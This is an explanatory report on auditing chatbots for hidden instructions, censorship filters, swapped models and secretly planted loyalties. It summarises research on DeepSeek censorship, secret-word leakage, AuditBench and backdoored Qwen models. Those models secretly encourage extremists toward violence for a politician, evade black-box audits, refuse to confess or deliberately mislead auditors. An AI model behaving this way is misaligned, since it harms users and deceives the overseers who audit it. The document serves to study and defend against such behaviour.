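The auditor should also state the persona in the user's message. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen put their phrases in the system prompt, which an outsider testing a finished product can't change. Some of Booz Allen's prompts also told the model it was an engineer at a defence contractor. That tests how the model plays a role, which may differ from how it treats a user in that job.

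### Combining language, persona and wording

Ten languages, ten personas and ten wordings make 1,000 combinations, so testing each one separately at the 5% level would produce about 50 false positives.

A small planned design avoids most of this problem. For the news chatbot, the auditor could write 60 questions about the owner's plants and match each with a control about the competitor's. A journalist and a teacher would each ask all 120 questions in Hungarian and German, which makes 480 answers. The auditor would write several wordings of each question and pick one at random each time, using the same wording for the question and its control. This keeps the result from depending on one odd phrase without a separate test of each wording. A word that might trigger an instruction, such as "lawyer", needs its own comparison, just as the persona does.

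The auditor then decides on three tests before seeing any answers:

1. Does the gap between the owner's and the competitor's plants differ between Hungarian and German?
2. Does it differ between the journalist and the teacher?
3. Does the difference between the journalist and the teacher depend on the language?

With only three tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The design also uses its data efficiently, because all 480 answers contribute to every test.

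An instruction that affects only one combination of persona and language is harder to find. Suppose it adds 24 points to the refusal rate for journalists who write in Hungarian and changes nothing else. The first test averages the journalist with the teacher, so it shows a gap of 12 points, and the second test halves the effect in the same way. The third test shows all 24 points, but its random error is about twice as large, so it is no more likely to detect the instruction. An auditor who suspects such an instruction should use the queries on that combination instead of adding more languages.

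An auditor who doesn't know which persona to suspect can again test in two stages, starting with a quick screen of many personas. The second stage should include placebo personas, which no plausible instruction would target. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used online shops and online education as placebo sectors, and Booz Allen included a football fan club and a local restaurant among its customer personas.

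With 19 placebo personas, the auditor can rank the journalist's result among all 20. If the chatbot treats journalists like everyone else, the journalist persona has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap. This works only if the placebos would make an honest chatbot about as cautious as a journalist would, so lawyers, researchers and campaigners are better choices than gardeners.

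## Telling a hidden prompt from training, filtering or a swapped model

Suppose the news chatbot is reluctant to discuss its owner's plants when asked in Hungarian, and that the gap between languages exceeds the noise floor, isn't explained by the control questions, and appears again in a second round with new questions. The publisher may have written an instruction that causes this, but the developer of the underlying model may also have trained it to behave this way, or a filter may be blocking some answers. The chatbot may also run on a cheaper model than the publisher claims, one that is worse at Hungarian.

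An auditor can narrow this down by asking the same questions in places where some of these explanations can't apply.

### Repeating the audit outside the product

If the chatbot uses an open-weight model, the auditor should first download the model and run it with no system prompt, using the developer's official chat template (the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends). No publisher or filter is involved in this test, so a gap between languages comes from the model's training.

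The auditor next sends the questions to other hosts, which are cloud companies that rent out access to the same model. This shows whether the first result depends on how the auditor set the model up. The auditor then tries the developer's bare interface, which lets programmers send prompts without going through a finished product. For a closed model, this interface is usually the best available substitute for the weights.

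The auditor should use the same questions and settings everywhere, with search off, and check that each host offers the same version of the model. They also have to test directly whether the chatbot's gap differs from the bare model's. Suppose the chatbot's difference in differences is 23 points and the bare model's is 10, each with a standard error of 8. Only the chatbot's figure is significant on its own. The two figures differ by 13 points, with a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily explain the difference, and the result wouldn't justify blaming the publisher.

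| Auditor's copy of the weights | Other hosts | Developer's bare interface | News chatbot | Probable source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | No gap | No gap | Gap | The publisher's product: a system prompt, a filter, extra training or a different model |
| No gap | No gap | Gap | Gap | The developer's service: a hidden prompt, a filter or a different version of the model |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap of the same size | The model's original training |
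| Gap | Gap | Gap | Larger gap | Training, plus something the publisher added |
| Gap | No gap | Gap | Gap | Training, with something on the other hosts suppressing the behaviour |
| No gap | Gap on one host | No gap | Gap | That host's prompt, filter or model, if the chatbot runs there |

Even the first row, which looks worst for the publisher, doesn't prove that there is a hidden instruction. Error messages or canned replies would point to a filter, but extra training is much harder to tell from a system prompt because both can produce natural, varied answers.

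### DeepSeek and Meta AI on different hosts

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) presents a method for finding behaviour specific to one provider by comparing a target model's answers with those of several reference models. Because it compares models, the method could also detect an instruction that acts equally in every language.

The method uses two scores. The first uses embeddings, as Kröger and Barkett's test does. The score for one question is the average cosine distance between the target's answer and each of the other models' answers, which is larger the more their meanings differ. Averaging this over all *N* questions gives the target's overall score:

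*D*<sub>embedding</sub> = (1/*N*) × Σ (average distance from the other models' answers to question *i*)

Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare this with the reference models' average using a one-sided Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two sets of scores have equal variances.

For the second score, a judge model rates each answer for evasion, slant and refusal. On the most detailed scale, 1 is neutral and 10 is full censorship. The target's deviation on question *i* is its own rating minus the median rating of the other models, and its overall score is the median of these deviations:

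*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(target) − median of *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(other models)

*D*<sub>judge</sub> = median of *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*N*</sub>

If the target gets an 8 and the seven other models get 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, the median is 2 and the deviation is 6. The one other model that refused makes no difference. The researchers test the result with a bootstrap. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate how far the target's score exceeds the reference models'. They do this 20,000 times to see how often the excess disappears.

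They applied both scores to eight models or services, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (one from DeepSeek and one hosted by Amazon), Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from the family that Meta AI uses. They asked 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, 100 on topics sensitive in the United States, and 50 about Meta. The last column gives the excess on the 10-point scale according to two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

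| Questions | Service | Embedding score | Reference models' average | Excess according to the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek | 0.056 | 0.023 | 6.0 and 7.0 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon | 0.029 | 0.032 | −0.5 and 0 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta | Meta AI | 0.052 | 0.027 | 2.75 and 2.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick on Amazon | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0 and 0 |

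In both cases, the provider's own version deviated and the version on Amazon did not. DeepSeek's service answered the American control questions much like the other models did, so general caution about politics doesn't explain its answers about China.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also treated each of the eight models as the target in turn. On the American questions, the embedding score flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI, but neither judge did. An unusual writing style can increase the distance between embeddings, so the researchers recommend screening with the embedding score and confirming with a judge.

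To check that the scores respond to a known influence, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from DeepSeek's service and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek's share set at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Both scores rose with DeepSeek's share, and a deviation was detectable after as little as one pass through the training data. But the check doesn't show how well the method would detect a subtle system prompt, because the researchers put the slant into the weights and used a slant that the method had already detected.

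The results also depend on the reference models, which were mostly Western. If four of the seven reference models had been Chinese models that refused the same questions, the median rating would have been a refusal, and DeepSeek's deviation would have been close to zero. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different set could give different results. They advise auditors to test every reference model as a target first and reconsider any that both scores flag, although this wouldn't reveal a bias that all the reference models share.

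The comparison makes it likely that the difference comes from the provider's service, but it doesn't show that a hidden prompt caused it. DeepSeek and Meta could each have used a prompt, a filter or a differently trained version of the model.

### Censorship in DeepSeek's weights

Other evidence indicates that DeepSeek-R1's weights contain censorship, despite the clean result on Amazon. CrowdStrike saw refusals when it ran the weights itself. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the open-weight release with 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, most of them drawn from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. In 86 of the topics, R1 censored more than 90% of its answers. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and either refused or gave a stock reply that praised China's position.

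Differences in scoring don't explain the disagreement well. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's judges would also have given a high rating to a refusal or to propaganda. Their use of a median can hide a lot of censorship, since a model that censored its answers to 49 of 100 questions and answered the other 51 normally would score zero. But at the rates Naseh and colleagues found, the median would have been high.

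The remaining explanations are that the questions were different or that R1 behaved differently on Amazon, perhaps because of how Amazon's service formatted the conversation. Neither study tested the same questions on both hosts. If Amazon's setup suppressed a trained behaviour, both results could be correct, and the case would belong in the fifth row of the attribution table. A clean result from one other host therefore doesn't prove that the weights are clean.

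Naseh and colleagues also measured how R1's censorship varies between languages. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three models from OpenAI and Meta did not flag as unsafe, then translated them:

| Language | Answers that R1 censored |
|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Farsi | 61.2% |

The English figure is 100% only because the test set was limited to questions that R1 censored in English. R1 might have answered some of them normally on a second try, so part of the drop in other languages could be chance. This can't explain much of the difference between Chinese and Farsi, though, because both sets are translations of the same questions. A news service built on R1 could therefore inherit a 38-point gap between these two languages.

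The form of the request also mattered. The researchers saw no sign of censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive texts, including 1,965 of the deleted articles. A filter that blocks certain words would probably have blocked many of these requests. The auditor of the news chatbot could paste in a newspaper report on the owner's plant and ask for a summary. If the chatbot summarises the report but refuses direct questions about the same facts, a simple keyword filter is an unlikely cause.

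Alibaba's QwQ-32B fits the second row of the attribution table. It clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 English questions when run locally. Naseh and colleagues report that it was much stricter on its official website, but they don't say by how much and could not determine what the website added.

### Reasoning that mentions what the answer omits

Some models show users their reasoning before the answer, which gives an auditor another clue to where information disappears. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In early 2025 they asked the model in Mandarin, through DeepSeek's own interface, to comment on 646 topics that had led Chinese censors to suppress articles.

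Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the question but the final answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, but that is weak evidence on its own, because a sample of 20 would contain no such case about one time in ten even if the rate were also 11%.

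The error messages almost certainly came from a filter outside the model. The source of the 72 mismatched answers is less clear. R1 may have learned to drop a topic when it moves from reasoning to answering, or DeepSeek's service may have replaced the answer. A finding by Naseh and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. The censored answers they got from the open-weight release typically had no reasoning at all. An auditor could ask a local copy of R1 about the 72 topics. If both its reasoning and its answers stayed on topic, DeepSeek's service must have removed the topics from the original answers.

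These rates look tiny beside those in *R1dacted*, but the two studies counted different things:

| Study | What the researchers tested | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | The open-weight release | Refusals and stock replies that skip the reasoning |
| Arbabi and Kerschbaum | DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's | Answers that differ from those of other models |
| Qiu and colleagues | DeepSeek's own interface, in Mandarin | Missing answers, and answers with no words from the question |

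A stock reply about Taiwan that names Taiwan would count as censorship in the first study but not in the last. Such replies made up 97% of the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected in English.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to measure subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers used words such as "government", "law" and "oversight" less often than V3's replies. On broad social questions, R1's answers made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", two words common in the Communist Party's newspaper.

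This comparison is less convincing than the first. V3 received only the reasoning, so it may sometimes have reviewed the text instead of answering the original question. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "objective", which such reviews would contain. V3 is also not a neutral standard, because Naseh and colleagues found that it censored about 13% of the questions that R1 censored.

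### When a hidden prompt looks like a swapped model

An auditor who compares hosts has to know that they all run the same model. Tests for this exist, such as IRIS, which looks for each model's biases in random numbers. Many of these tests collect many answers from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model, then check whether the two sets could have come from the same source. A hidden system prompt also changes the answers, so an honest host that adds one can look as if it has swapped the model.

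Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often this happens. They took five small open-weight models and changed only the system message. The model was always the same, so every alarm was false:

| System message | MET | RUT | LLMmap (adapted) | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single blank space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
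| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The first three columns show results for existing tests that compare text. A system message of one blank space set off a false alarm in MET on three of the five models. Some chat templates insert a default system message when a request has none, so the space may have replaced a whole sentence of default text.

Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, compares models by the tools they choose rather than the wording of their answers. It gives the model a task, such as sending an email, and several tools that would do the job equally well. Models differ in which tools they tend to choose, and a system prompt about tone or customer service usually doesn't affect that choice. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when it compared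 a model with itself. But system prompts with instructions about how to call tools caused false alarms on two of six models.

The two kinds of test are more informative together. If the text differs from the trusted copy's but the tool choices don't, the host has probably kept the model and changed the prompt or template. If both differ, the host may have swapped the model or added a prompt strong enough to change its choices. Compressing a model to save memory can also change both. At the strongest compression tested, MET flagged both models and AgentProv flagged one.

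The test requires an interface that accepts tool definitions, which a consumer chatbot usually doesn't offer. It is therefore most useful for checking the hosts the chatbot is compared with.

Another check uses the token count the host reports. An auditor who knows the official template can calculate how many tokens a message should take. If the host always reports more, it may have added text of its own. Wang and colleagues ran this check on 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found that 44% departed from the official template.

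The 44% includes services that reported fewer tokens than expected and others that reported different numbers for identical messages, so it isn't the share that had hidden instructions. Only nine services had a steady surplus, and for five of those it was a single token, which is too short for an instruction. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, for a Llama model. Even this may be harmless, because the researchers' expected count left out the date lines that the official template adds to newer Llama models.

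The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' comparison of the tests on nine real services. Five had a surplus of tokens, and on four of these MET reported a different model while AgentProv did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden prompts misled MET. But in three of those four cases the surplus was a single token, and the tests disagreed in the same way on two of the four services with no surplus. Nobody outside the hosting companies knows which model each service ran.

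A large token count would be weak evidence of hidden instructions in the publisher's chatbot, since everyone expects it to have a system prompt. A surplus of several hundred tokens on a supposedly bare interface would be much more suspicious, because it would mean that the auditor's "no prompt" comparison had a prompt.

### Follow-up questions

Auditors can also look for signs of the hidden prompt itself, most obviously by trying to extract its text. Two less direct methods test for its effects on material unrelated to the suspected topic.

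In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) followed each of a model's answers with about 50 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some were about the answer, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and others were general, such as "Can you create images?" They recorded the probability of a yes to each question and trained a simple classifier to recognise which patterns of probabilities went with a harmful system prompt.

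| Task | Harmful instruction | Accuracy with GPT-3.5 | Accuracy with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | Answer incorrectly or be harmful | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Programming | Secretly insert bugs | 99.1% | 100% |

The programming result is more relevant, because that prompt told the model to behave normally on everything except code. The other task used crude instructions, one of which cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 87% to 32%. An auditor would notice that drop without follow-up questions. The probabilities of the model's original answers alone reached 84.8% and 90.3% on that task, so the follow-up questions added only about two points.

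The classifier needs labelled examples from models with and without the harmful prompt. An auditor who knows which model the news chatbot uses could create these by running that model with an ordinary newsroom prompt, first without the suspected instruction and then with it. But the publisher's real prompt will differ from both versions in many harmless ways, and the classifier might react to those differences. The published accuracies don't cover that situation.

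Consumer chatbots don't report probabilities either, so the auditor would have to estimate them by asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers. In one of Sam and colleagues' tests, using such estimates made little difference to performance. But asking 50 follow-up questions ten times each takes 500 queries for a single original answer.

### Words that leak into stories

The other method depends on models being bad at ignoring what is in their prompt. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in the system prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but the stories often reflected its meaning. When the word was "violin", for example, one model described a character finding an old stringed instrument and a bow.

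A second copy of the model then read two stories and had to decide which one came from a model with a given secret word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid anything related to it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
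| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

With the stronger instruction, most models wrote stories so unlike the secret that the reader usually picked the wrong one. Claude Opus, told to avoid "patience", wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. A score far below 50% is also informative, but an auditor would have to know how the operator worded the instruction to know whether to expect a high or low score.

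These percentages are less certain than they look from the 420 trials per model. Each model wrote one story for each of 15 words, and the trials paired those same 15 stories in every possible way, so one story that makes its word very obvious affects many trials. The leakage still appeared with other sets of words, but it was weaker with 15 randomly chosen nouns, for which the four highest-scoring models in the table fell to between 60% and 70%.

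How much a model leaks depends heavily on the kind of writing. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because models kept telling the same ones. Claude Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama clearly leaked. An auditor trying this should therefore ask for stories, if the chatbot will write them.

For the news chatbot, the auditor could collect stories from the chatbot and from the same model without the publisher's prompt. A judge would then read them in pairs, one from each source, without knowing which was which, and choose the story more closely related to industrial pollution. If it chose the chatbot's story in far more than half of the pairs, the topic might be in the prompt. The judge needs a specific topic to look for, so this method can test a topic the auditor already suspects but is unlikely to reveal a new one.

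A real system prompt is also much longer than a single secret word, and Holtzman and West suggest that a longer prompt might hide the secret among other influences. Even if pollution leaked into the stories, that would show only that the prompt mentions pollution. The publisher might, for example, have told the chatbot to cover pollution carefully and disclose who owns the plants.

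## Hidden objectives and loyalties that black-box audits miss

If an audit of the news chatbot finds nothing, the chatbot may be honest or the auditor may have asked the wrong questions, and an outsider can't tell which. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour, and count how often each method misses it. Some of the methods' worst results so far come from tests on secret loyalties.

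### What a secret loyalty is

A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that someone intentionally gives a model so that it favours a particular actor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) calls this actor the principal, and gives hostile states and executives at AI companies as examples. If the publisher of the news chatbot secretly trained its model to protect the owner, that would also be a secret loyalty.

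A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one fixed flaw into a program whenever it receives a certain password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help the principal in every conversation and choose the method itself. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes it as an open question whether anyone could build a broad loyalty with current methods.

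*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems with secret loyalties could help a small group seize power. A coup normally requires the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did much of their work, a person who had secretly made those systems loyal would need far fewer people to cooperate.

The closest public case to a hidden loyalty may have been an accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who made it. If so, Grok had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, but the effect on its users was much the same.

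### Five levels of auditor knowledge

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger planted a narrow loyalty to one politician, whom they call A, in three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

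All three versions acted on the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that met this condition. The rate was at most 2.5% with users who held no extreme views or were extremists opposed to A, and at most 1% with extremists who supported another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques that use fixed prompts. The auditor asked about the loyalty directly, wrote the beginning of the model's answer, or wrote the beginning of its private notes. In the other two techniques, the model continued plain text without any chat format, or wrote the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each of five levels of knowledge, so every percentage in the table comes from 150 answers:

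| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus whom it favours | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

A technique that fails to reveal the loyalty in thirty answers could still succeed several per cent of the time, so the zero results for single techniques prove little. But none of the 1,350 answers that the three models gave at the first three levels revealed the loyalty.

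The failure at level 3 is the most surprising, because that auditor knew that extreme users activate the loyalty. The auditor probably failed because the user must also want to help A, and an auditor who doesn't know A's name can pose as an extremist but support the wrong politician.

An answer counted as a hit only if it tied the loyalty to A, to extreme supporters and to the encouragement of extreme acts. This strictness was justified because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. Even with this standard, the judge model was wrong about a third of the answers it flagged, and people had to remove the false positives by hand. But a real auditor might have followed up a partial clue that counted as a miss under it.

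At level 4, at least five of 150 answers from each model correctly revealed its hidden loyalty. Untrained versions of the same models produced no correct revelations at any level. A real auditor, who wouldn't know the truth, would have difficulty telling the correct answers from the invented loyalties.

The auditor of the news chatbot is roughly at level 4, because readers have already named the owner in their complaints. An auditor with no particular suspicion about a chatbot is at level 1.

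### Other politicians and untrained models

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program in which one model tries to bring out bad behaviour in another through long conversations, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Up to level 4, the scores didn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones. At level 5, Petri posed as angry supporters of A who were ready to take extreme action. Human readers of the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one.

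However, they also found behaviour that looked loyal in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to anyone and probably went along with whatever an extreme user wanted. These percentages are rough, since each model had only 20 conversations. Still, an auditor who tested only the suspect model and saw it encourage A's supporters could easily have accused an ordinary model.

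Comparing politicians helps with this problem, and it's the same idea as asking the news chatbot about a competitor's plant. The researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place. With the fixed prompts, 9 of 50 answers revealed a loyalty to A, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. With Petri, A stood out on three of the four scores, but no longer did when they repeated the Petri comparison at level 4.

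In principle, an auditor at level 1 could test every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors would have to choose which combinations to test first.

The models tested were small, and the loyalty was unusually narrow. A loyalty that slanted ordinary political answers would benefit its principal far more often, but it would also give auditors more chances to notice it.

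### From one hidden objective to 56 models

The best-known earlier test was more encouraging. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that had scored the model's answers during training. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed.

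People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so it is hard to use it to compare many auditing tools. *AuditBench* replaces the teams with an investigator agent, a model that runs the audit by itself. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some praise the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and 12 of the 13 tool sets added one more tool. It audited every model 16 times with each set. In each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

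| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text without chat format, the model writing the user's message, or the agent writing the start of the answer | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Plain text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User messages, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Start of the answer, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
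| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three tools with prompts from a second model use the same basic techniques as the three in the second row, but they worked much better. On its own, the agent used these techniques poorly. It never tried the plain-text tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could write the start of an answer, it often chose words that the audited model would probably have produced anyway. The second model supplied 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, which tested a much wider range of inputs.

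The agent rarely discovered through ordinary chat that a model favoured Anthropic researchers, because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. When the tool had such a model write the user's message in many different settings, some of the invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent tried this persona and saw the special treatment. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor of the news chatbot could find a rule about journalists in the same way, if the product let them have the model write user messages.

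Extra information could also distract the agent. With no extra tool, it discovered the models' concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but with Petri's summaries it did so in only 37, because it spent much of its effort on problems the summaries suggested. But the summaries raised its success with models that defer to mistaken users from 17 to 41 of 64 audits.

The agent's success also depended on how the models had been trained. Some had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and all had then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training, and in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. In the hardest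 group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that a company has deliberately slanted.

These figures probably overstate how well an outsider could do with a consumer product. They allow ten guesses, while someone making a public accusation gets only one. The three best tools also need an interface that lets the auditor remove the chat format, write the beginning of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's message. The researchers call these tools black-box because they don't need the weights. But most chatbot apps offer none of these options and don't let users replace the system prompt. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

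### Would another language have helped?

Neither Lamerton and Roger nor *AuditBench* tested whether comparing responses across languages would expose the hidden behaviour. Research on how trained behaviour carries over between languages suggests that this comparison would seldom have been enough.

The auditor's main problem with the loyalty to politician A was finding the right question, and switching languages doesn't solve that. Suppose the model acts on the loyalty in 70% of triggering conversations in English but only 20% in Hungarian. If one in 1,000 of the auditor's conversations meets the triggering condition, the loyalty appears in 0.07% of all English conversations and 0.02% of Hungarian ones. Detecting that difference would take about 28,000 conversations in each language, by the sample-size formula for two rates. If every conversation met the condition, about 12 in each language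 would be enough, but by then the auditor would already have seen the loyalty in English.

The gap between languages might also be small, since trained behaviour sometimes spreads almost evenly across them, as political slants did in Weeber and colleagues' study. Ordinary chat in one language is already enough to detect behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery.

Another language could be more useful for getting a model to confess. The *AuditBench* models that had learned their behaviour from documents admitted it on about half of the test prompts before they were trained not to confess, and rarely afterwards. Refusals don't always carry over to languages that safety training neglected, so a model that denies its behaviour in English might still admit it in one of those languages. The model organism that admits underperforming only when asked in Spanish does this, but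 its makers designed it to.

Researchers could test the idea easily, because the *AuditBench* models are public. They could translate the questions that used to produce confessions into ten languages and count how many produce confessions again. They would need to ask the untrained Llama model the same questions, because a model with weak safety training in a language may agree to almost any accusation. Such agreement could be very misleading, as the untrained 1.5B model shows.

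### What a fuller interface and the weights add

Access to a model's internals (white-box access) gives an auditor more places to look, but it doesn't guarantee success. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that both black-box and white-box methods produced confident wrong guesses when models were instructed to mislead auditors.

The easiest way to improve audits may be to let auditors write the start of the model's answer. This could help them considerably, and a company could allow it through its interface without giving them the weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compared ways of extracting a fact, such as the user's gender, from models trained to hide it. Writing the start of the answer worked best in all settings. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped consistently, but less. In *AuditBench*,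 five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

The weights are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to ask about. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect's internal activity with that of a reference model:

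1. Train the reference model until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's on thousands of ordinary prompts.
2. Give both models a large, varied set of new prompts.
3. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' internal activity still differs.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to activate the hidden behaviour, so the reference model doesn't learn it. Prompts that activate it, or come close, should rank highest, where the auditor can read them and form a suspicion. This could help an auditor move beyond level 1.

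One of the test models slanted its answers on economic policy only when the user claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The ranking for this model scored 0.63, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For political censorship in Qwen2.5, the ranking scored 0.54 with one measure of difference and 0.30 with another, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

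These are useful hints rather than reliable detections. The researchers had also asked for a few groups of prompts close to the planted triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection lacked such prompts would probably get a worse ranking. The method also examines only the weights, so it wouldn't reveal an instruction the publisher put in the system prompt.

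### What the training data adds

An auditor with the training data can look for the examples that taught the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each was, without telling it to look for a loyalty. They did this for three training sets in which different shares of the conversations taught the loyalty:

| Share that taught the loyalty | Conversations with the highest concern rating | Of these, taught the loyalty |
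|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny, but in each case someone who read the few flagged conversations would have come across the loyalty. The fixed-prompt audits of models trained on these sets found nothing until the auditor knew about A, and almost nothing at level 4. According to the work's conference abstract, defenders will probably need data monitoring and white-box audits as well as black-box tests.

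This loyalty was easy to spot in the training data because the conversations openly encouraged political violence. A publisher that wanted its chatbot to leave out a fine could train it on ordinary summaries that never mention the fine, and no single summary would look alarming. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that training data can also pass on behaviour through examples that seem innocent, so inspecting their content isn't enough.

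An auditor who has both a model's weights and its training data can try to make the model describe what it learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each suspect model. They first measure how the model's internal activity on its own training data differs from its activity on neutral text. The adapter keeps that difference active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual.

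The new method detected all seven behaviours in the test, including switching to French after a particular marker and giving false answers to trivia questions. An earlier adapter, trained once on other models and then reused, described some behaviours almost every time and others never. Where it failed, it described a wrong behaviour in more than 95% of its answers. The new method roughly halved the rate of these false reports, but an auditor would still have to check each report against the model's behaviour.

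The reports also predicted broader misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the training examples. An auditor can therefore learn things from the model that they might miss by reading the data alone.

### What the system prompt adds

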